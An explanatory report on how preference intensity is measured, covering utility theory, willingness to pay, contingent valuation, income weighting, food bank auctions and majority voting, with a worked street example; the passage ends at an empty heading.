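# How prices, ballots and pairwise comparisons register the strength of preferences

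## What preference intensity is and when it can be measured

Preference intensity is how much a person prefers one option to another. It can differ between people who prefer the same option. For example, two neighbours may both oppose a new road, one mildly and the other strongly enough to move house. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have tried to measure preference intensity for more than a century, largely because most collective decisions help some people and hurt others, and it seems to matter whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

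Procedures for finding out what people want differ a good deal in how much intensity they record. The price a buyer will pay depends partly on how badly the buyer wants the thing. A ballot with one vote per person records only which option the voter prefers. Survey scales, voting schemes in which people can buy extra votes, and the side-by-side comparisons of two items that AI developers use to train language models fall in between. This report uses "channel" to mean any procedure that turns preferences into a recorded signal.

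### One number with a sign and a size

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten represent the direction and strength of a preference with a single number, *u*, which measures how a person values a proposed reform relative to the status quo on a scale from −1 to 1. The sign of *u* is the person's preference orientation, positive if they want the reform and negative if they want to keep the status quo. The absolute value, |*u*|, is the preference intensity. Someone at −0.9 and someone at −0.1 both prefer the status quo, but the first prefers it much more strongly.

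The three researchers link this number to behaviour. The nearer *u* is to either end of the scale, the more likely the person is to take action that requires time, effort or money, such as voting. They later used that link to test rival questionnaires. The link is a little loose as a definition, because a person with two jobs and no savings may care a great deal and still neither march nor donate. It is safer to define intensity as the size of the gap in value between the two options, and to treat behaviour as evidence about that gap.

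Certainty is one of several ideas that are easy to confuse with preference intensity. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of answers from a language model. The answers in the first pair differ only by an obvious spelling error in one of them. In the second pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would confidently choose the better answer in both pairs, but the choice matters far more in the medical case.

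Preference intensity also differs from how important a topic is to someone. As Cavaillé and colleagues point out, someone may feel strongly about a policy area but be content with the current law, and so care only moderately about a given reform. Someone else may care little about the area but dislike the current law enough to back a change. Intensity also differs from strength of emotion, which social psychologists measure as "attitude intensity". A tenant can calmly work out that a rent rule is worth a great deal to her. Nor does an intense preference have to be stable. Psychologists associate strong attitudes with resistance to change, but preference intensity depends on the gap between a reform and the status quo, which can shrink suddenly if the status quo changes.

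### Order and gaps

For much of the twentieth century, most economists doubted that preference intensity had any scientific meaning. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, trace the doubt to Vilfredo Pareto and the "ordinal revolution" that followed him. Economists of Pareto's school wanted to base utility, a number that represents how much a person values an outcome, on observable choices alone. A choice of tea over coffee shows only that the person ranks tea higher.

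Information of this sort is ordinal. It concerns only the order of the options, so any utilities that keep that order fit it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. The gap between tea and coffee equals the gap between coffee and milk in the first set, but is more than twelve times as large in the second. If preferences have only an order, neither set is more correct than the other.

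If utility numbers show only the order of outcomes, any calculation that depends on their sizes is unreliable, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One coin flip leads to an outcome with utility 2 or one with utility 4, for an average of 3. A second leads to utility 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second coin flip now looks better.

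Cardinal information concerns the relative size of gaps. It survives only a change of unit and a shift of the zero, that is, a transformation of the form

*u′* = *a·u* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0.

Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit works this way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit, 20 is 68 and 30 is 86. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. But the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30 on both scales. In general, subtracting one value from another removes *b*, and dividing one gap by another removes *a*, so the ratio of two gaps is a real feature of whatever the scale measures.

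With only two options, a suitable *a* and *b* will turn any pair of numbers into any other pair in the same order, so a single gap has no size on its own. It has a size only relative to something else, such as another issue, a sum of money, a probability or another person's gap. Every channel that registers intensity relies on a comparison of this kind.

### Five people on a street

The differences between channels are easier to see in an invented example. A council is deciding whether to open a street to night deliveries. Ana, Ben and Cy would gain, and Dee and Eve would lose.

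| Resident | Change in wellbeing if the street opens | Worth of one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cy | +2 units each | 0.02 units |
| Dee, Eve | −5 units each | 0.1 units |

The gains add up to 6 and the losses to 10, so opening the street lowers total wellbeing by 4. The last column gives each person's marginal value of money, which is how much an extra dollar adds to their wellbeing. It is usually higher for the poor, and it matters for any channel that uses money.

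The example assumes that one unit is the same amount of wellbeing for all five people, though nobody has measured these numbers. This assumption provides a right answer to check each channel against, which no real council has.

People often confuse three questions about such a case. One is whether Dee minds the deliveries more than she would mind losing her bus stop. Both preferences are Dee's, so we can compare their strength on her own scale, in any unit.

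Another question is whether Dee's loss is larger than Ana's gain. Cardinal information about each person does not answer it, because each person's preferences are measured on a separate scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people with exactly the same preferences over three holidays, including gambles on them. The options might range from a living hell to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other, yet both would make the same choices. Some economists and philosophers doubt that comparisons between people have any meaning.

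Adding up the gaps requires further assumptions. The total for the street is the sum, over the residents, of *u*(open) − *u*(closed). Shifting anyone's zero doesn't change this sum, because *b* cancels in each difference, but changing someone's unit does. If the figures for Ana, Ben and Cy are doubled, their combined gain becomes 12 and the total goes from −4 to +2, although none of the five would choose differently. Even with a common unit, adding the gaps assumes the moral judgment that a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever gains or loses it. A person could accept that Dee loses more than Ana gains and still think the council should decide by majority or by the residents' rights.

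### How a plain choice can reveal a gap

Choices can reveal the intensity of people's preferences as well as their order, depending on what the options are. Measuring intensity therefore doesn't always require asking people for numbers.

Suppose the council also proposes to remove Dee's bus stop, a loss of 3 units for her. Two separate yes-or-no questions would show that she objects to both changes, but not which she objects to more. If the council instead tells Dee that one of the changes will go ahead and asks her to choose which, she gives up the bus stop. This choice between two packages shows that the deliveries would be the larger loss, without asking her to rate either one. The council can narrow down how large that loss is by repeating the question with different changes to the bus stop, such as moving it one block, moving it two blocks or removing it.

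The method assumes that the value of the bus stop to Dee does not depend on whether the lorries come. If she needs the bus mainly to sleep at her sister's on delivery nights, each gap depends on the other, and the package choice measures neither. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, state the same requirement for using money as a yardstick. They call it difference independence, meaning that the gaps on one dimension must stay the same whatever the level of the other.

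Whitfill and Slocum found this problem in the training of language models. People who label training data usually see two answers to a single prompt and pick the better one. Suppose model A beats model B on one prompt by correcting a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B beats model A on two other prompts through better spelling and style, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that relies only on such within-prompt choices can always pick the most preferred model, because the data don't show how to weigh one prompt against another. Having people choose between the two models as wholes would provide that information, and they would still only have to make a choice.

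### The standard gamble

The best-known way to infer from choices how strongly a person prefers one option to another uses probability as the measure. Frank Ramsey proposed it in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. The person compares getting a middling option for certain with a lottery between the best option and the worst.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works it through with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set *u*(Amsterdam) = 0 and *u*(Cardiff) = 1, which merely fixes the zero and the unit. Then offer a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery that leads to Cardiff with probability *p* and otherwise to Amsterdam, and adjust *p* until the person is indifferent. Suppose that happens at *p* = 3/4. Then

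*u*(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. If the end points were 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. An option better than both anchors can be placed in the same way. If the person is indifferent between Cardiff for sure and an even chance of Paris or Amsterdam, Paris must have utility 2 when Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

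Dee can take the same test. Suppose the worst prospect for her is an all-day truck route, a loss of 20 units, and the best is the quiet street she has now. Night deliveries, a loss of 5, are three quarters of the way from worst to best, so she is indifferent between having them for certain and taking a gamble with a 3/4 chance of quiet and a 1/4 chance of the truck route. She would give the same answer if night deliveries were a loss of 50 and the truck route a loss of 200. The test therefore shows how the gaps between Dee's outcomes compare with each other, but not how they compare with Ana's.

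The calculation assumes that people value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the usual reasoning here runs backwards: instead of going from utilities to the best choice, the investigator goes from choices to the utilities that would account for them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works exactly when a person's preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms:

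- Completeness: the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, at the same probability, into two options does not reverse their order.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities matter, so a lottery over lotteries is as good as the single lottery it boils down to.

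Continuity looks doubtful when the worst outcome is terrible. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, but the same people will take the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

People's choices satisfy independence less often. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. When they then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options. The first choice implies that 0.34 × *u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*(2,500) + 0.01 × *u*(0), and the second implies the reverse. No assignment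 of utilities fits both choices, so the method cannot find a consistent scale for these people.

### Attitudes to risk

Even a person who satisfies every axiom may give answers that combine strength of preference with attitude to risk. Dyer and Sarin describe someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip for eight or none. The standard gamble therefore puts three oranges halfway up the scale from none to eight. That may be accurate, since the first three oranges may be worth as much to this person as the next five. But someone who values every orange equally and dislikes gambling might give the same answer. For that person, three oranges are only three eighths of the way up the scale, and they accept three instead of the coin flip's average of four because they want to avoid the risk.

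Mixing strength of preference with attitude to risk does no harm when predicting which lotteries someone will take, but it does when measuring intensity, and specialists have disagreed about how much. John Harsanyi argued that preferences over lotteries should depend only on the strength of preference for the outcomes, in which case the gamble measures the right thing. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because they held that strength of preference does not involve risk. Dyer and Sarin side with the critics, but their alternatives also have problems. Willingness to pay introduces money as a second good. Asking people to compare gaps by introspection avoids both risk and money, but no observed choice can confirm the answers.

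Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this experimentally with sums of money, measuring each person's utility in four ways. In the first, people judged the strength of their preferences directly by introspection, with no choices and no risk. The second and third used the sure amount that a person finds as good as a lottery, with the better prize at a probability of 1/3 in one version and 2/3 in the other. The fourth was the trade-off method from Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1996), which is designed so that the probabilities cancel. The experimenter finds how much a lottery's main prize must rise to make up for a fixed cut in its consolation prize, then repeats this from the higher prize. Each rise compensates for the same cut at the same odds, so each must add the same amount of utility.

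When the researchers used the standard formula, three of the methods gave similar utilities, but the lotteries at 2/3 gave different ones. The likely cause is probability weighting, a central part of the psychological model called prospect theory. People tend to treat a 2/3 chance as if it were noticeably smaller, but take a 1/3 chance more or less at face value. Once the researchers corrected for this, the utilities from all four methods no longer differed significantly.

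This evidence suggests that much of the apparent contamination by risk comes from how people handle probabilities, which an investigator can correct for. The result also lends some support to introspection, which many economists had dismissed as meaningless. However, it covers only gains of money, measured one person at a time. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a similar finding from a health study in which the outcomes were different shares of a person's time spent with migraine. Neither study tests whether one person's unit is the same size as another's.

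## What willingness to pay measures

Money seems to provide the common unit that gambles and introspection lack, since a dollar is the same for everyone. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get one option instead of another. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes it as the price at which a buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying. From that indifference, we can work out how WTP depends on the strength of a preference, and what else it depends on.

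### Gap divided by the value of a dollar

Suppose a person has *m* dollars. Suppose also that their wellbeing is the sum of two parts: the value *v* of whichever option they have, and the value of their money, at λ units of wellbeing per dollar. Here λ is the marginal value of money, the last column in the table of the five residents. If the person moves from option A to option B and pays *p* dollars, their wellbeing goes from *v*(A) + λ*m* to *v*(B) + λ(*m* − *p*). At the highest price they would accept, the two are equal:

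*v*(B) + λ(*m* − WTP) = *v*(A) + λ*m*.

The term λ*m* cancels, which leaves

WTP = (*v*(B) − *v*(A)) / λ.

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the gap in wellbeing divided by the marginal value of money. A large WTP can therefore come from a strong preference or from having a lot of money.

Economists call preferences of this form quasi-linear. The form assumes that the value of the options does not depend on how much money the person has, which is the difference independence that Dyer and Sarin require of money as a yardstick. It also assumes that each dollar is worth as much as the one before, so that λ stays fixed over the sums in question. When both assumptions hold, WTP divides all of one person's gaps by the same λ, so it gives their order and ratios correctly. Dee, for whom a dollar is worth 0.1 units, would pay $50 to stop the night deliveries and $30 to save her bus stop, in proportion to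 her losses of 5 and 3 units.

A dollar is worth more to a person who has less money, so the formula is only approximate and works best for small sums. Suppose Dee has $200 a month to spare and values that money at 20 × ln(*m*), which makes a dollar worth 0.1 units at the start. She would then pay about $44 to stop the deliveries instead of $50. To avoid a loss twice as large, she would pay about $79, less than twice as much. Her WTP still ranks her losses correctly, but it understates how much worse the larger one is.

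### The street in dollars

Applied to the whole street, the formula gives these amounts.

| Resident | Gap in wellbeing | Worth of one more dollar | WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cy | 2 units each | 0.02 units | $100 each to open the street |
| Dee, Eve | 5 units each | 0.1 units | $50 each to keep it closed |

The three gainers would pay $300 in all and the two losers $100, so a council that adds up dollars would open the street. Multiplying each person's dollars by their own λ gives a gain of 6 units of wellbeing and a loss of 10, so opening the street lowers total wellbeing by 4 units. Dee cares two and a half times as much as Ana, but a dollar matters five times as much to Dee, so her WTP is half of Ana's.

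In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave what became the standard defence of adding up dollars anyway. If the gainers would pay more than the losers, they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. On this street, Ana, Ben and Cy could pay $40 each, and the council could give $60 each to Dee and Eve. Ana would keep 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 units of her gain, and Dee would end up 6 − 5 = 1 unit better off. All five would prefer this package to a closed street.

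So the dollar totals do show that a deal exists which everyone would accept, but that deal includes the payment. If the council opens the street without paying anyone, Dee and Eve still lose 5 units each, even though someone could have compensated them.

### What a price leaves invisible

Most WTP is never recorded, because shops post a price instead of asking for it, and people buy or walk away. A purchase shows only that the buyer's WTP was at least the price. The sale of a $60 lamp produces the same record whether the buyer would have paid $61 or $600. Economists call the difference between WTP and price the buyer's surplus, and it accounts for most of the intensity of buyers' preferences.

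Sales show even less about how strongly people who don't buy want something. Suppose a pair of soundproof shutters costs $60. Ana buys a pair if they would add more than 1.2 units to her wellbeing, but Dee buys only if they would add more than 6. If the shutters are worth 1.3 units to Ana and 5 to Dee, Ana buys and Dee doesn't. Anyone who uses sales figures to judge who suffers from noise will conclude that Ana does and Dee doesn't, even though the shutters would help Dee more.

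A seller can learn more by varying the price. The number of buyers at each price traces out a demand curve, which shows how many people have a willingness to pay (WTP) above each amount. The area below the curve and above the price is the buyers' total surplus. The curve shows how WTP is distributed across the group but not how much each person would pay, and both WTP and surplus are still measured in dollars.

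### Making an honest answer the best answer

Simply asking people for their WTP invites strategy. A shopper who expects the answer to affect the price has a reason to name a low figure, and a resident who wants a park and expects others to pay for it has a reason to name a high one. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes the reason to shade the answer. Experimenters usually call it BDM, and it runs as follows:

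1. The participant states the most they would pay.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random.
3. If the stated amount is at least as high as the drawn price, the participant must buy at the drawn price. If it is lower, there is no sale.

The stated amount decides whether the participant buys but has no effect on the price they pay. Suppose the shutters are worth $50 to Dee. If she states $70 and the price drawn is $60, she pays $60 for something worth $50 to her. At any price below $50 or above $70, overstating makes no difference. If she states $30 and the price drawn is $40, she misses a purchase that would have left her $10 ahead, and understating gains her nothing at any other price. Whatever price is drawn, stating $50 does at least as well as stating any other amount.

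However, this incentive is weak when errors are small. If every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely, an answer that is off by *d* dollars costs the participant *d*²/200 dollars on average. An error of $20 costs $2 and an error of $5 costs about 12 cents, so a participant has little reason to think hard about the last few dollars.

Schmidt and Bijmolt describe auctions that work on the same principle. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The familiar rising-price auction is slightly less informative, because the winner stops bidding when the last rival drops out and never shows how high they would have bid.

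All of these methods require a good that can be sold. That rules out products that don't exist yet and public goods such as cleaner air, which can't be sold to households individually. For these, researchers have to ask people what they would pay and rely on their answers. When the good is public, economists call this contingent valuation.

### What people say and what they pay

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, a gap known as hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had measured both hypothetical and actual WTP, using the same method for both. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, but a few studies with very high ratios, the largest about 25, raised the mean to 2.60.

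For ordinary consumer goods the bias seems to be smaller. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that stated WTP exceeded real WTP by 21% on average. Contrary to common marketing advice, they found that asking for WTP directly was more accurate than inferring it from choices between products that differ in price and other features. For everyday goods, their model predicts an overstatement of 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect ones. For specialty goods, which people put more effort into shopping for, the figures are 28% and 40%.

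A later meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated the overstatement at about a factor of two. Two of the remedies it examined reduce the bias. "Cheap talk" is a script that warns respondents before they answer that people usually exaggerate, and certainty correction adjusts for how sure respondents are of their answers.

Murphy and colleagues found that the factor by which people exaggerate grows with the amount. If the factor were the same for everyone, it would cancel out when researchers compared the intensity of preferences. In their simplest model, a stated $10 corresponds to an actual payment of roughly $10, but a stated $32.50 corresponds to about $16, so a stated ratio of more than three to one shrinks to about 1.6 to one. The model compares averages from different studies, so it can't show that any one person exaggerates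 their strong preferences more than their weak ones. It does suggest that researchers can't correct stated amounts by dividing them all by the same number. Murphy and colleagues stress that economists have no agreed theory of why the bias occurs.

### Paying to get and being paid to give up

Dee could put a dollar figure on quiet nights by saying either what she would pay to keep them or what she would accept to lose them. Under quasi-linearity, both answers are $50. If each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets more money, the two answers differ. With $200 to spare and the logarithmic value of money used above, she would pay $44 but would want about $57 in compensation.

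In experiments the gap is often far wider. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported the best-known case in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave coffee mugs to one group, the sellers, and asked for the lowest price they would accept. A second group, the choosers, had no mugs and were asked how much money they would find as good as getting one. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money, but the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12. Differences in wealth can't explain this, because a mug is too cheap to change how much a dollar is worth to someone. The researchers attributed the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain.

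Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler disputed this reading in 2005. When they trained participants thoroughly in the BDM procedure, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their decisions anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. Their result suggests that many sellers in earlier experiments were haggling out of habit.

Part of the gap may also be rational where nothing can replace the thing at stake. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) cites a theoretical demonstration by Michael Hanemann that the amount people would pay and the compensation they would accept need not be close when a change in quantity, rather than price, is imposed on them. For example, a household that loses its view can't buy it back, whereas it can respond to a higher bread price by buying less bread.

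The result can depend on whether the council measures what people would pay or what they would demand. If Dee and Eve have a right to quiet nights and would demand three times what they would pay, their total rises from $100 to $300 and ties with the other side's. The council therefore has to settle who holds the right before it knows which amount to measure.

### The birds in the oil ponds

More basically, stated WTP may not track the size of the benefit at all. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, governments seemed likely to use contingent valuation to claim damages, and Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to study the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read that migrating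 waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and were asked how much they would pay for covers over the ponds. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000.

The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Average willingness to pay was a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In a second survey, Desvousges and colleagues asked 1,607 people about protection from oil spills and varied the form of the question. Of the respondents who chose their own figure, 3% named $1,000 or more, while 34% of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes.

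Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that we should expect results like these. In their account, the question calls up a typical image, such as an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The respondent has a feeling about the image and looks for a dollar figure to express that feeling, rather than converting a stable preference into dollars. The number of birds barely matters because the image contains one bird. The $1,000 result also fits, because any number people are made to consider tends to pull their answers towards it.

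Their evidence also includes a study in which visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged 37 public problems. Some stated their WTP for a remedy, while others rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The average answers to each question ranked the problems in much the same order, with correlations between WTP and the three ratings from 0.76 to 0.84. This is what one would expect if WTP and a simple rating express the same feeling.

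The dollar answers were much noisier, though. Differences between the problems accounted for only 4% of the variation in stated WTP, compared with 8% to 16% for the ratings. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with a finding from laboratory studies of perception. When people judge the loudness of tones by naming any number they like, some use numbers in the tens and others in the thousands, though they presumably hear much the same thing. People use dollar amounts in a similar way when nobody supplies a reference point. If this is right, the difference between two people's stated WTP depends on the gap in wellbeing, the marginal value of money and a personal scale that may be arbitrary. Distributional weights based on income can correct for the marginal value of money, but not for the personal scale.

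Stated WTP can even put two options in the wrong order. Kahneman and colleagues tested seven pairs of problems, each with one environmental problem and one public health problem. Among people who priced the two separately and gave different amounts, an average of 41% would pay more for the health programme. Among people who had to choose which programme to keep, 66% kept the health programme. The researchers suggest that someone who considers a threatened coral reef alone compares it with other ecological problems, and doesn't notice that human health matters more to them until they consider the two together.

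### The defence of surveys

Defenders of contingent valuation accept that a careless survey can produce answers like those about the birds, but they deny that every survey must. Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger version of a good, and WTP was significantly higher for the larger one. Nineteen of these studies concerned goods that people value largely without using them, such as endangered species and remote forests. Critics expect the method to be weakest for such goods.

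Carson also criticises the bird survey. People filled it in by themselves at a mall, and a few very large answers distorted the averages. The questionnaire described the three programmes as saving "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a reader could reasonably see all three as small. After trimming the most extreme answers, he found a significant relationship between WTP and the percentage of birds saved. But he concedes that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

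Other apparent failures may be sensible answers. Respondents in Kentucky would pay less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than three quarters of them, probably because they doubted that anyone could save every farm. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, respondents valued two rises in the water level highly but a third much less. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers.

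Statistical significance is a weak test, however, because a large enough sample can detect a trivial difference. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, point out that the expert panel that advised the American government on the method in 1993 wanted answers to respond adequately to the size of the good, and that it later warned against relying on significance alone. One measure of adequacy is the scope elasticity, the percentage change in willingness to pay for each 1% change in the quantity of the good. Economic theory allows any value between 0 and 1, and some researchers have proposed a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5.

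The bird survey does very badly by this measure, with an elasticity of about 0.02. A survey on chlorinated drinking water that Carson and his colleague Robert Mitchell have cited as a success has an elasticity of about 0.2, since a risk roughly 600 times as large raised WTP only from $3.78 to $15.23. In another survey, WTP was $28.54 for one wilderness area with about a tenth of the total acreage and $78.90 for all 57 areas, an elasticity of about 0.4. In their own survey, Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. Average WTP was 1,086 kroner for a small spill and 1,869 for a very large one, and these were the only two sizes for which it differed significantly. Lopes and Kipperberg found more sensitivity to size once they allowed for factors such as respondents' doubts that the prevention would work.

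Some of these low figures may be accurate, because the ten-thousandth bird may matter less to someone than the first. Lopes and Kipperberg found 13 explanations of scope insensitivity in the literature, and diminishing value is among the most basic. But diminishing value and the one-bird image predict much the same answers, and no one has an independent measure of the gap to check them against.

Critics have proposed a stricter "adding-up" test, in which WTP for two goods together must equal WTP for the first plus WTP for the second once the person has the first. Carson objects that the test, as they propose to apply it, assumes quasi-linear preferences and need not hold for other reasonable preferences. This is a fair defence of the surveys, but an analyst needs quasi-linearity to read WTP as a gap divided by a constant. An economist who drops that assumption to defend the surveys can no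 longer treat the ratio of two WTPs as the ratio of two intensities.

Carson reports that richer respondents often state higher WTP, especially for large changes, and takes this as a sign that the answers are meaningful. Kahneman and colleagues report that the correlation between income and stated WTP is usually low or absent, and take this as a sign that the answers are arbitrary. Both correctly assume that genuine WTP should rise with income, because a dollar is worth less to the rich. So the more accurately a survey measures WTP, the more its results favour richer people.

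The OECD notes that contingent valuation remains controversial despite thousands of studies and wide use in policy, and that the economist Jerry Hausman was still calling it "hopeless" in 2012. The evidence indicates that good surveys can usually distinguish larger benefits from smaller ones, but that the difference in dollars is a poor guide to how much the benefits differ in value.

### Weighting dollars by income

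The street example suggests an obvious repair, which is to multiply each person's WTP by their marginal value of money before adding. Nobody can observe λ, so governments that do this estimate it from income. A common formula is

weight = (median income / person's income)^η,

where η describes how quickly a dollar loses value as income rises. At η = 0 every dollar counts the same. At η = 1 a dollar to someone on half the median income counts double, and at η = 1.4 it counts about 2.6 times.

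The choice of η can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each earn 3.2 times as much as Dee and Eve. At η = 1.4, a dollar of Dee's counts for about five of Ana's, which is the true ratio in the example, and the street stays closed. At η = 1, the losers' $100 counts as $320 against the gainers' $300, so the street still stays closed. At η = 0.9, the $100 counts as about $285, and the street opens. Researchers estimate η from behaviour such as saving and risk-taking, and their estimates differ by more than this.

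In the United States, Circular A-4 guides federal agencies in assessing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version calls for a description of who gains and who loses but provides no weights. A November 2023 revision allowed weights for the first time and suggested an η of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the White House budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, allows weights, and the 2022 edition uses an η of 1.3.

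Opponents of weights often accept that a dollar matters more to the poor, but they argue that taxes and benefits can redistribute money more cheaply than decisions about individual roads and regulations can. On this view, the council should open the street, take the larger dollar gain and leave Dee's poverty to the tax system. The argument is strong if taxes and benefits do then help Dee, but if they don't, she loses sleep and receives nothing in return. Weights based on income are also crude, since two people with the same salary may differ in debts, health and dependants.

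### Markets when needs are hidden

In *Redistribution through Markets* (2021), Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour study what a market designer can do without knowing anyone's income. Each trader in their model has two private values, one for the good and one for a dollar. Trading behaviour reveals only the ratio of the first to the second, which is a buyer's willingness to pay or the lowest price a seller would accept. A seller who accepts a low price may have little use for the good or may badly need cash, and the sale doesn't show which.

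The ratio can still carry statistical information that the designer can use, for example if people who sell at low prices are poor more often than other sellers. When sellers as a group are poorer than buyers, the best design in the model resembles a tax. Buyers pay more than sellers receive, and the designer gives the difference to the sellers in equal lump sums. When need varies widely among people on the same side of the market, and their behaviour gives some indication of it, price controls can do better than a free-market price, even though they prevent some people who want to trade from doing so.

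The result overturns the usual presumption that a free market allocates goods to the people who benefit most from them. In the model, that presumption holds when a dollar is worth the same to everyone. The result doesn't justify price controls in general, because they send some goods to people who value them less, and whoever designs them must know how need and willingness to pay are related in the population.

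### Food banks and a currency of their own

Another remedy is to keep the bidding but replace the money. Feeding America, a network that distributes donated food to more than 200 US food banks, did this in 2005. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, described it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

Before the change, food banks waited in a queue. When one reached the front, headquarters offered it a truckload of whatever had come in, and it had a few hours to accept or refuse. Headquarters knew roughly how many poor people each food bank served but not what was already on its shelves, so it might offer potatoes to a food bank with a warehouse full of local ones.

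Under the new system, each food bank receives an allowance of "shares", an artificial currency that it can spend only on food from the network. Food banks that serve more poor people get more shares. Food banks bid for truckloads in sealed auctions twice a day, and Feeding America redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks using the same measure of need. Food banks can save shares for later, and small ones can borrow. Prices can go below zero, so a food bank can earn shares by taking an unwanted load.

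Shares are useless outside the system, so a food bank that bids for cereal gives up other food it could have bought. Its bids therefore show how much it wants cereal relative to pasta or frozen chicken, which a yes or no in the queue could not show. Local wealth affects these bids less than it would affect bids in dollars.

The food banks wanted very different things from what they had received under the queue. In a later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or about $115 million a year, by sending it to different places. Food banks also got food from closer to home, and donors responded by giving over 100 million more pounds of food.

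The shares that food banks bid for food from Feeding America don't measure whether a meal matters more in Idaho or in Alabama. Two food banks that bid 1,000 shares for the same truckload may face very different levels of hunger, because a share is worth more to a food bank that has fewer of them per person it serves. Feeding America compared the food banks' needs itself when it chose the formula for distributing shares, before any bidding began.

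## What a one-person-one-vote ballot leaves out

Voting takes money out of the comparison, so what a dollar is worth to each person doesn't affect the result. If the council holds a ballot on night deliveries, Ana, Ben and Cy vote to open the street, Dee and Eve vote to keep it closed, and the street opens by three votes to two. Dee's loss is still larger than Ana's gain, but the ballot counts them equally, whereas in dollars her loss counted for half as much as Ana's gain.

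A ballot between two options records which option each person prefers and gives every preference the same weight. In effect it replaces each person's gap *u* with its sign, +1 for open and −1 for closed. The signs add up to 3 − 2 = +1, so the street opens, although the gaps add up to −4. The result would be the same if Dee and Eve stood to lose 500 units each. Lalley and Weyl (2015), in *Quadratic Voting*, quote the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that one person, one vote guarantees everyone a minimum share in public decisions but also sets a maximum, so citizens can't show how much their convictions differ in strength.

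### The intensity problem

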